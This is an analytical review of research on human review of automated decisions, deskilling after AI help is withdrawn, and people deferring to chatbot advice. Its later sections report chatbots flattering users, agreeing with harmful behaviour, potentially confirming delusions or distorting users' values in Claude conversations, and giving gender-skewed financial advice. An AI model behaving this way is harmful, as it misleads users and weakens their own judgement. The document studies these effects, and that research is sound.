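A right to human review helps only if the reviewer can reach a different decision from the software. Under a test the Dutch regulator proposed in 2025, reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

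The Uber case shows how hard it can be to establish whether anyone reviewed a decision. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in Uber's driver suspensions and in removals for low ratings. Uber says its policies include human reviews and that it never automated permanent removals, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year of a five-year case and leaves out temporary suspensions. In its reply to the fine, Uber did not say how long its reviewers spend on a case or how often they overrule the software, which would be more informative than knowing that the reviews exist.

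Authority to overrule the software is also of little use without information the software lacks. If the software flags a driver for a long detour, a reviewer who sees only the same map has no reason to disagree, but asking the driver may reveal that the police had closed the road. Store managers' overrides likewise helped when the managers knew something missing from the sales records.

But the reviewer's employer may have little reason to look for such information. A retailer loses money when a manager approves a bad stock order, whereas if a platform wrongly suspends a driver while other drivers are waiting nearby, the driver bears most of the cost and passengers may not notice. Without an outside check, such as a court or regulator, the cheapest review for the platform is a quick one that agrees with the software.

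Even so, reviews can correct serious mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported and don't show how the reviews were done, but they suggest that many suspensions were mistaken and that appeals sometimes succeeded. The workers may have gone without income in the meantime, so the directive's requirement that a person decide before the suspension should protect workers more than a right to appeal afterwards.

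Workers also need to know about their right to contest decisions before they can use it. The Dutch regulator found that nearly two in five people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. In 2025, the European Commission proposed a change that may weaken the general data protection rule behind the Uber fine. It would let companies leave a decision entirely to software in some cases, even where a person could have made it.

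Review is much less suited to pay. The drivers in the Oxford study averaged about 5,800 trips each, and nobody could reasonably appeal against thousands of offers one at a time. A reviewer would also need a rule for deciding whether a £6 offer should have been £7, and dynamic pricing provides no public rule. *Should algorithms dictate the price for gig workers?* (Savickas, 2026) reports that politicians in Lithuania argued in June 2026 about whether a person or software should set the price of a ride or delivery. But a driver who can only accept or reject an offer has no more control over it when a manager sets the price than when software does.

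The directive's rules on consultation and private communication may therefore matter more for pay than its rules on review. They give workers a chance to question the pricing system before it changes and to compare their pay. A driver can't tell from one £32 payment whether it is unusual, but drivers who pool their records can find out how Uber divides thousands of fares.

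## What happens to skill when AI help is taken away

The worry about dependence is that people will lose the ability to do tasks that still need doing. Vladimir, the London Uber driver, had the opposite problem, because he could still do a calculation that Uber's new pay rules had made useless. The best evidence on dependence comes from medicine, arithmetic and programming, where researchers have given people AI and then measured how well they did without it. Performance fell in some studies, even after a few minutes of help, but not in all of them. The result seems to depend a lot on what people asked the AI to do.

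### How help can weaken a skill

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for relying on something outside one's head, such as a shopping list or a calculator, to reduce the thinking a task requires. Most offloading is harmless, but people who hand over the part of the work that builds or maintains a skill lose the practice they need to keep it.

*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), which models how tools change people's abilities, draws on a meta-analysis of 53 studies that found unused cognitive skills faded about twice as fast as physical ones. A faded skill may be recoverable, because people can struggle to recall something they haven't lost. In the paper's model, it comes back if the person loses the tool before the skill has declined too far. Someone who hasn't compared insurance policies for years may struggle with the first one but find the third quite easy.

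*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests two reasons why people give up sooner once AI help is taken away. People who see an AI finish a task in seconds may start to expect it to take seconds, so doing it themselves feels harder than before. People who never struggle with a problem may also not learn what they are capable of. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments measured how often people gave up and did not test why.

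Poor performance without the tool can therefore have different causes. An accountant who used to balance the books by hand and no longer can has lost a skill and needs retraining. A trainee who has only ever used the software never learned the skill and needs teaching from the beginning. A colleague who can do the work but puts in less effort when the software is down still has the skill and may only need a good reason to try.

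### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared roughly three months before the software was introduced with three months after.

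| | Before AI | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

But this was an observational study that compared two periods, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as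 another possible cause.

The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 compared with 62 before, and adenomas are much more common in older people. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, but only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, which treats a 61-year-old like an 85-year-old. However, the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so this should have raised the detection rate.

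The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls. This could be regression to the mean, since a more ordinary period usually follows an unusually good one. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study lacked data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do much of the examination.

Detection was lower than before even with the software on, although the difference was not statistically significant. Doctors could have stopped looking carefully, or the patients or workload could have changed. Doctors still found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

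Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that other changes in their abilities are unlikely to explain the result, because such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. This is reasonable, but it also makes it less likely that they forgot how to spot adenomas. The researchers suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image while the software was on. A habit of waiting for the software to point something out could do harm, but it should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

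### Later results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it and after they gave it up for good. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

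| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with it, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no sign that these doctors had kept the improvement.

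This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a harmful effect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, which is almost as large as the fall in Poland. The software had not helped these doctors, so they may have paid little attention to it and never come to depend on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the software was removed.

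Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the fall in Poland may have been a temporary effect that disappears once the software is removed. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, makes this explanation less convincing. In a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. However, doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could have hidden a loss.

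The Polish finding is a warning, but later research has not confirmed it. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues described it as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

### Fractions with and without GPT-5

Randomised trials are better at isolating the effect of AI. Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 Americans online for three such trials. In the first, 354 people solved fraction problems, some as simple as 5/6 − 1/3 and others with up to three steps. The researchers randomly assigned 191 people to have OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, and the other 163 to work alone. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one.

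The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone did the same three problems without help. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

| Unaided test | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
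|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test if GPT-5 answered for them. This rule and an attention check removed 26% of the people working alone but only 3% of those with AI. If everyone excluded would have failed all three final problems, both groups would have scored about 55% without the exclusions. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the exclusions could account for most or even all of the 17-point gap.

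In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before the AI was available and used the results to decide whom to exclude. Similar shares of both groups dropped out. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points, or about one extra unsolved problem for every six people, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, the differences were larger and the sample was smaller.

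AI help seems to have lowered unaided performance, but probably by less than the first experiment suggests. Skipping can explain at most about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest came from wrong answers, which could be due to less practice or less care.

Another possible cause is annoyance. People who have just lost a tool that did everything for them may not feel like doing fractions, especially when they get paid anyway. Someone choosing a mortgage would have a stronger reason to keep trying. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also gave the people without AI a sidebar and then took it away, but it contained only solutions they had already seen, so losing it can't have been as irritating as losing GPT-5.

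### Learning a new programming tool

Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised trial at Anthropic to see how AI affects learning a new skill. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to write code using Trio, a Python programming library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The engineers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. Using AI saved about two minutes, which was not statistically significant. The largest gap was on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. The engineers without AI had made more errors during the task, and Anthropic attributes the gap to what they learned from fixing them.

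No engineer in this trial lost a skill, because none had known Trio beforehand. Those with AI finished the work but learned less from it than those without. The result is more credible because Anthropic sells coding assistants and had no obvious interest in finding it. But the sample was small and the quiz came straight after the task, so the engineers with AI might have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of coding studies that found no significant overall effect of AI on learning.

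Researchers have found a similar result in schoolwork. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave secondary-school students AI for maths practice. Students with unrestricted help did better during practice but worse on their own afterwards than students who had never had AI. A version that guided students through the work largely avoided this harm. According to Maier and colleagues, the students with unrestricted help didn't realise their performance had suffered.

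### Asking for hints instead of answers

In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people's results varied with how they had used GPT-5.

| Main use of GPT-5 | Share of AI group | Solved unaided | Change since the test before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | −11 points |
| Getting hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | +5 points |
| None | 12% | 89% | +11 points |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had access to AI, who solved 77%. But people chose how to use GPT-5, and those who ignored it solved 89%. Having an AI without using it can't teach anyone fractions, so these people were probably better at fractions or more determined, although the earlier test hadn't shown a significant difference. The people who asked for hints may also have been different from the start.

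The same caution applies to the engineers. The 12 who relied on AI to write or debug their code averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Another 12 asked for explanations or only asked about concepts, and these groups averaged at least 65%, about the same as the engineers without AI. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), people solved board-game puzzles with an AI and then similar ones alone. Those who had explained their thinking to the AI tended to do better alone, and those who had asked it for the solution tended to do worse.

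Maier and colleagues randomly assigned 704 people to different versions of an assistant for fraction problems. It gave guidance by default and full answers only on request. Having this assistant made no significant difference to later performance. People who had used it solved 62% of the unaided problems, compared with 65% for people who had worked alone. Fewer than 40% of users ever asked for a full answer, which may explain why the assistant did so little harm. Participants also knew that an unaided test was coming, unlike the people who suddenly lost GPT-5.

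After each problem, some people saw a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to pay attention to next. They asked for fewer full answers and solved 67% of the unaided problems. The evidence that the message helped is fairly weak, since the 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. Their score was also close to that of people who had worked alone, so the message may prevent a loss of skill without teaching anything extra.

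Other participants earned fewer points when they asked the assistant for an answer. They used it less but solved only 58% of the problems on their own, so using AI less was not enough to improve their skills.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using puzzles in which 124 people had to put six objects in order. Two groups could ask an AI to reveal an object's position in exchange for a deduction from their score, which was smaller for one group than the other. A third group had no AI help. The group with the smaller deduction used the AI about twice as often as the group with the larger one. All three groups improved with practice, but the group with the smaller deduction improved least. They placed 1.32 more correct objects per minute at the end than at the start, compared with 1.66 for the group with the larger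 deduction and 1.95 for the group without AI. These differences were statistically weak.

In Wu and colleagues' analysis, the share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help predicted how much they learned, but the number of requests did not. A shopping agent could apply this finding by asking the user to pick from a few products before it reveals its own choice. Most people would find that tiresome when buying toothpaste, but it might be worthwhile for insurance.

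### If the tool is always there

Perhaps losing a skill doesn't matter if a better tool is always available. Few people today can shoe a horse, and hardly anyone minds. Testing people without the tool would then put them in a situation they never face. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots adenomas, doctors can concentrate on other tasks, such as checking that the camera sees the whole surface of the bowel. A test of unaided detection would measure their decline in spotting adenomas but not their improvement at these other tasks.

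The objection is often right. Zhou cites a meta-analysis in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points, from 36.7% to 44.7%. If using AI also lowered doctors' detection rate without it by 6 points, the overall rate would still rise as long as they used AI in more than 43% of examinations. If they used it in 95%, the overall rate would rise by 7.3 points.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the 8-point benefit is an overestimate. If doctors in those trials did worse without AI because they were using it on other days, the comparison exaggerated the software's benefit. In the Polish data, AI appears to add about 3 points compared with the days when it was off, but nothing compared with the period before doctors started using it.

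The objection also assumes that the tool is available when people need it. In November 2025, an outage at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026). A person buying a washing machine can wait until the next day, but a supermarket in the Co-op's position has to keep ordering food. A large price rise can also put a tool out of reach, and customers who can no longer do the job themselves must either pay or go without.

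Access to an AI tool doesn't help when the tool itself is wrong. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the ability to find errors suffered most. AI makes fewer mistakes as it improves, and a second AI can catch the first one's mistakes, but only if it doesn't make the same ones. Someone also has to know what a good result looks like. A letter in the journal Endoscopy, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the Japanese study, examinations with AI found invasive cancer less than half as often as those without. The letter suggests that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. If so, a hospital that looked only at the overall detection rate would think the software was a success.

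A shopper could have the same problem with an agent that always finds the cheapest insurance. The premiums would be low, but a shopper who had stopped reading policies might not notice what they excluded until making a claim. People may accept bad advice even when they have the skill to spot the mistake, and without that skill they can't catch it.

Employers may not notice the loss either. Wu and colleagues found that people did better with AI than they later did alone, so a manager who only sees work that staff did with AI could overestimate how well they would do without it.

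The objection is weakest for newcomers. Experienced people can supervise a tool because they spent years doing the work. If AI takes over the junior tasks, a firm saves money now but may have nobody to supervise the tool in ten years. Each firm can hope to hire people who learned elsewhere, but this fails if every firm stops training juniors. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studies information systems, worries in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) that future programmers may not understand the foundations of coding.

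The evidence on medical trainees is more hopeful so far. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that Polish doctors who trained with AI later did better in their own examinations than those who trained without it, though the study covered only six people. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did not get worse either. The type of help may explain why these results look better than those for the engineers. Software that points out a polyp shows trainees what they missed but still leaves them to handle the camera and judge what is there, whereas an assistant that writes the whole program leaves much less to practise.

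Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. These measures would take time, and doctors would miss more adenomas with the AI off, so they make most sense where an outage or an undetected error would do serious harm.

### From ten minutes to ten years

Liu and colleagues' experiments took about 15 minutes, while people make economic decisions throughout their lives. The effect of one session can't be multiplied by the number of sessions, because if each one lowered the share of fraction problems people could solve by 6 percentage points, nobody would be able to solve any after the thirteenth. The researchers tested people immediately afterward, so they can't tell whether the effect would build up and then level off or be gone by the next morning.

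Longer studies have other weaknesses. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study by Rani and colleagues (2026) in which people answered new questions right after using AI, and their accuracy declined over several weeks. The study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom or harder questions could also explain the decline.

The evidence closest to everyday economic work comes from a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila's team, which followed a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, but that hardly matters here, because it still did the work that would have kept them in practice. This is better evidence of lost skill than a 15-minute session of fraction problems, although it comes from only one group of accountants.

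How much skill a person can lose also depends on how often they make the decision. Someone who chooses home insurance once a year gets little practice, so an agent that takes over the choice can't remove much. A supermarket manager who orders stock every day has far more skill to lose. Lost skill is therefore probably a greater risk in people's jobs than in their shopping, although households are also at risk because shopping teaches people what things cost and what they want.

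The short trials may exaggerate how readily people give up, because nothing depended on the answers. They may also understate the effect of lost practice, because 12 fraction problems are far less practice to lose than ten years of stock orders.

None of these trials involved shopping, setting rents or ordering stock. A retailer could run one by randomly choosing some of its managers to order without software for a month each year, then comparing all managers' orders during a planned software shutdown. It should keep measuring after the first day, because a manager who is back to normal by the third order was only out of practice, while one who is still struggling after the thirtieth has lost the skill or never had it.

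## People who let a chatbot decide for them

People can keep a skill and still not use it if a chatbot gives them an answer first. Someone with two job offers might describe both to a chatbot, which replies that the second is better because it offers more room to grow. They could treat this as advice and ask themselves whether they want room to grow and whether the chatbot has enough information about the firms to compare them. Or they could accept the second offer without considering either question. They may end up in the same job either way, so the outcome doesn't show whether they made the decision themselves.

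In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting a chatbot's verdict "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps control of the reasoning. They argue that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative and so feel less need to check them. A chatbot can word a guess as smoothly as a fact, without the hesitation that may warn people when a human adviser is guessing.

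People who agree with an AI's conclusion also look less closely at its reasoning, according to evidence cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, and chatbots often supply conclusions that people like. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that several language models gave more sycophantic advice than humans did, flattering people or agreeing with them too readily. In a study published in Science, chatbots tended to go along with users who described harmful or illegal behaviour, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). But the team behind the study made a model more critical just by having it begin its answer with "wait a minute", Stanford University (2026) reports.

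### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They counted a conversation as disempowering if it made a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead them about whether they are suited to other work, or lead them to put pay above the creative work they care about. It might also write a cover letter that hides their real motives, and they might send it unchanged.

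It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk of harm even if the doctor uses it well. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

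In a mild case involving actions, a user might ask "should I send this now?" but keep the final say. In a moderate case, the user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions, and in a severe case, many decisions in different parts of life. For beliefs, cases range from Claude leaving a minor factual error uncorrected to Claude confirming a delusion. For values, they range from a user occasionally asking for Claude's opinion to relying on Claude for moral judgements in general.

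| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Handing over actions was the most common problem at the mild and moderate levels and the rarest at the severe level. This may be because a severe case, by definition, involves many kinds of decision, and a single conversation usually covers only a few. Someone who asks Claude to choose their job on Monday and their pension on Tuesday could count as two moderate cases.

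The rates are also less precise than they look. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on every case except the severe ones. Rare categories are especially sensitive to mistakes. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for beliefs, those errors would make up about two thirds of the severe cases. The model could also miss real cases, particularly if it failed to recognize bad advice that Claude had also failed to recognize when giving it.

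Roughly 8 to 10% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, the highest rates of any topic. The figure was about 1.2% for business and finance, and under 1% for education and career. The last two categories probably include a lot of routine work, such as fixing a spreadsheet or summarising a textbook, which would hide a higher rate among people deciding what to do with their savings. When people handed over actions to a chatbot, careers and money were common subjects, though less common than personal relationships.

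Users had usually asked Claude to decide for them, with requests such as "what should I do?" and "write this for me", and they rarely objected to the answers. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgement and that Claude went along with it.

### Ratings and the trend over time

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) predicts that people will eventually prefer to depend on AI. The ratings fit that prediction, but people may also like clear answers, and many of those answers may have been good.

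People gave below-average ratings when the conversation showed that they had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgement against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". However, regret was one of the signs used to identify these cases, so the low ratings are unsurprising. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

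A company that trained its chatbot only to earn high ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses in training to score answers, using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make such replies much more or less common, so Anthropic's training was neither strongly encouraging nor reliably discouraging them.

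Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It rose partly because more conversations concerned personal topics, but it also rose within those topics. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the main reason. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. For example, if Claude made fewer basic errors, fewer people would have left ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample. The trend is a reason to keep measuring, but it does not show that the average user was giving up more decisions.

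### What a low rate means for a billion people

If a billion people each had one chatbot conversation a week, the rates above would imply about 770,000 conversations a week with severe potential to distort beliefs and nearly 9 million with a moderate handover of actions. This assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users, which they may not.

These figures count conversations, and the share of people affected could be very different. Suppose every user has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year. If severe cases were spread at random, about a third of users would have at least one in a year, which would call for better answers from the chatbot. If they all came from users whose every conversation was severe, only one user in 1,300 would be affected, but those users would need much more help than better answers. Severe cases are probably far from evenly spread,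 because they were more common among users who seemed vulnerable or dependent.

Transcripts also can't show what people did after they closed the chat. Someone who asks whether to resign and replies "perfect" to the answer may hand in their notice, or may talk to their partner and stay. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could detect a consequence only if the user mentioned it in that conversation. They found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They treat these figures as probable minimums, because people who regret a decision have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

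### Following a wrong answer

An experiment can show how people respond to bad advice, because the researcher knows which advice is bad. Shaw and Nave ran three such experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, using puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. Many people would say the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents.

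In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

The second figure overstates how gullible people were, since many would have fallen for the tempting answer without the chatbot. Accuracy is a better measure. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot available, people solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, although people looked at only about half of them. If those who looked would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, then out of every 100 people who saw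 a wrong answer, about 46 would have solved the puzzle alone, and seeing the answer caused about 27 of those 46 to get it wrong.

People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly if they had received more wrong answers. This matters because doubt prompts people to check. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The AI in that study was almost always wrong by design, so the effect of a mostly reliable AI is unknown.

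In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they answered 32.6% of puzzles correctly, compared with 46.9% for people with no time limit. Under the same 30-second limit, regular users of the chatbot scored 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, which suggests that the quality of the chatbot can matter more than a person's own ability when time is short.

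In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without these incentives and feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were more selective about when to follow it.

But even people with incentives and feedback did worse when the chatbot was wrong, solving 45.5% of puzzles compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback would be much harder to reproduce in ordinary life, where someone who chooses a poor pension fund may not find out for 30 years.

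### Advice about careers and savings

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to discuss either a personal problem or their hobbies with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Among people who had discussed their careers, 64.8% said they had. Even when an automated rater classed the advice as high-stakes, people said they followed it more than 60% of the time.

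Most people therefore seem willing to act on a chatbot's advice about serious matters, but this doesn't show that they surrendered their judgement, since they may have considered the advice and found it sensible. Automated checks flagged very little of it as harmful. The measure was also loose, as 59.5% of the people who talked about hobbies said they had followed advice too. Discussing a problem produced no lasting gain in well-being compared with discussing a hobby, so following the advice did not clearly improve people's lives.

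There is better evidence about the quality of chatbots' financial advice. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for help with spending, saving and investing. They adjusted the requests to fit simulated people of different ages and incomes, sent them to GPT-5.2, and calculated what would happen to someone who followed its advice every year for life.

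Most people would come closer to what economists usually recommend. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. They invested mainly in funds that spread money across many companies, and held less in shares as they grew older. Many of the real respondents had little saved at any age. Two newer or rival models gave similar results.

The advice also had faults that someone who accepted it without question might never notice. It relied on round numbers and simple rules, and it led people to cut their spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had enough savings to avoid doing so. If millions of people followed the same rules, they would save in more similar ways, and their cuts after job losses could reduce total spending across the economy just as a recession began.

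What people wrote also affected the answer. GPT-5.2 recommended a smaller share in stocks when women wrote the request than when men did. About two thirds of the difference in diversified funds came from what they had written. The rest appeared when the researchers changed only the stated gender in the same request. Wealth at 60 was about 5% higher with men's requests than with women's, and the gap was similar for people with high and low financial literacy. A person who hands over an investment decision therefore still influences the result through the way they ask, probably without realising it.

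A chatbot can also correct a mistaken belief about money or strengthen it, depending on its instructions. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) found that a chatbot told to correct people's financial misconceptions greatly weakened them, and in one experiment the effect remained ten days later. A chatbot told only to discuss the misconception had no effect on average, but 27.6% of the people who talked to it became more convinced of their mistake, compared with 10.8% of people who did an unrelated task. About half of this difference also appeared when people just wrote down their own reasons, so the chatbot was not the only cause.

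People who knew less about finance found the correcting chatbot more credible and changed their minds more. That helped them because the chatbot was right, but the same trust would make them easier to mislead if the chatbot were wrong.

### When it makes sense to follow

Without a chatbot, people would often have no adviser. Ross and colleagues point out that many households cannot afford a financial adviser, and that human advisers have their own biases and conflicts of interest. A chatbot can also widen people's choices. For example, someone who has only used a savings account may learn that diversified funds exist. Shaw and Nave note that AI can suggest options for people to think through themselves.

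Following an adviser without checking can also be rational. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment was wrong about half the time, yet people who could use it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those working alone. A more reliable chatbot would have helped them more. If a chatbot picks the better of two pension funds 90% of the time and a person alone does so 60% of the time, the person should usually follow it. Overruling the chatbot helps only if the person is right more often than the chatbot in the cases where they overrule it, as with store managers' changes to orders.

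### Testing for surrender

We can't tell from how often people follow a chatbot's advice whether they are relying on it reasonably or have surrendered their judgement to it. A better test is whether they follow good advice more often than bad or accept both alike. People who are using their judgement should reject at least some of the bad advice. Shaw and Nave's experiments allow this comparison for people who opened the chat.

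| Conditions | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

By this test, people came close to surrender in ordinary conditions, but were much further from it when they were rewarded for accuracy and could see their mistakes. The negative gap under time pressure may be due to chance. The puzzles are also a severe test, because the wrong answers were the ones people find most tempting.

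A small gap can still be reasonable if the adviser is rarely wrong or little is at stake, as when a chatbot chooses a toothpaste. People who can't spot each error can also be selective by dropping an adviser that has often been wrong. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found little sign of this in everyday moral dilemmas, where a chatbot's past performance did not affect how persuasive it was. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have put people off.

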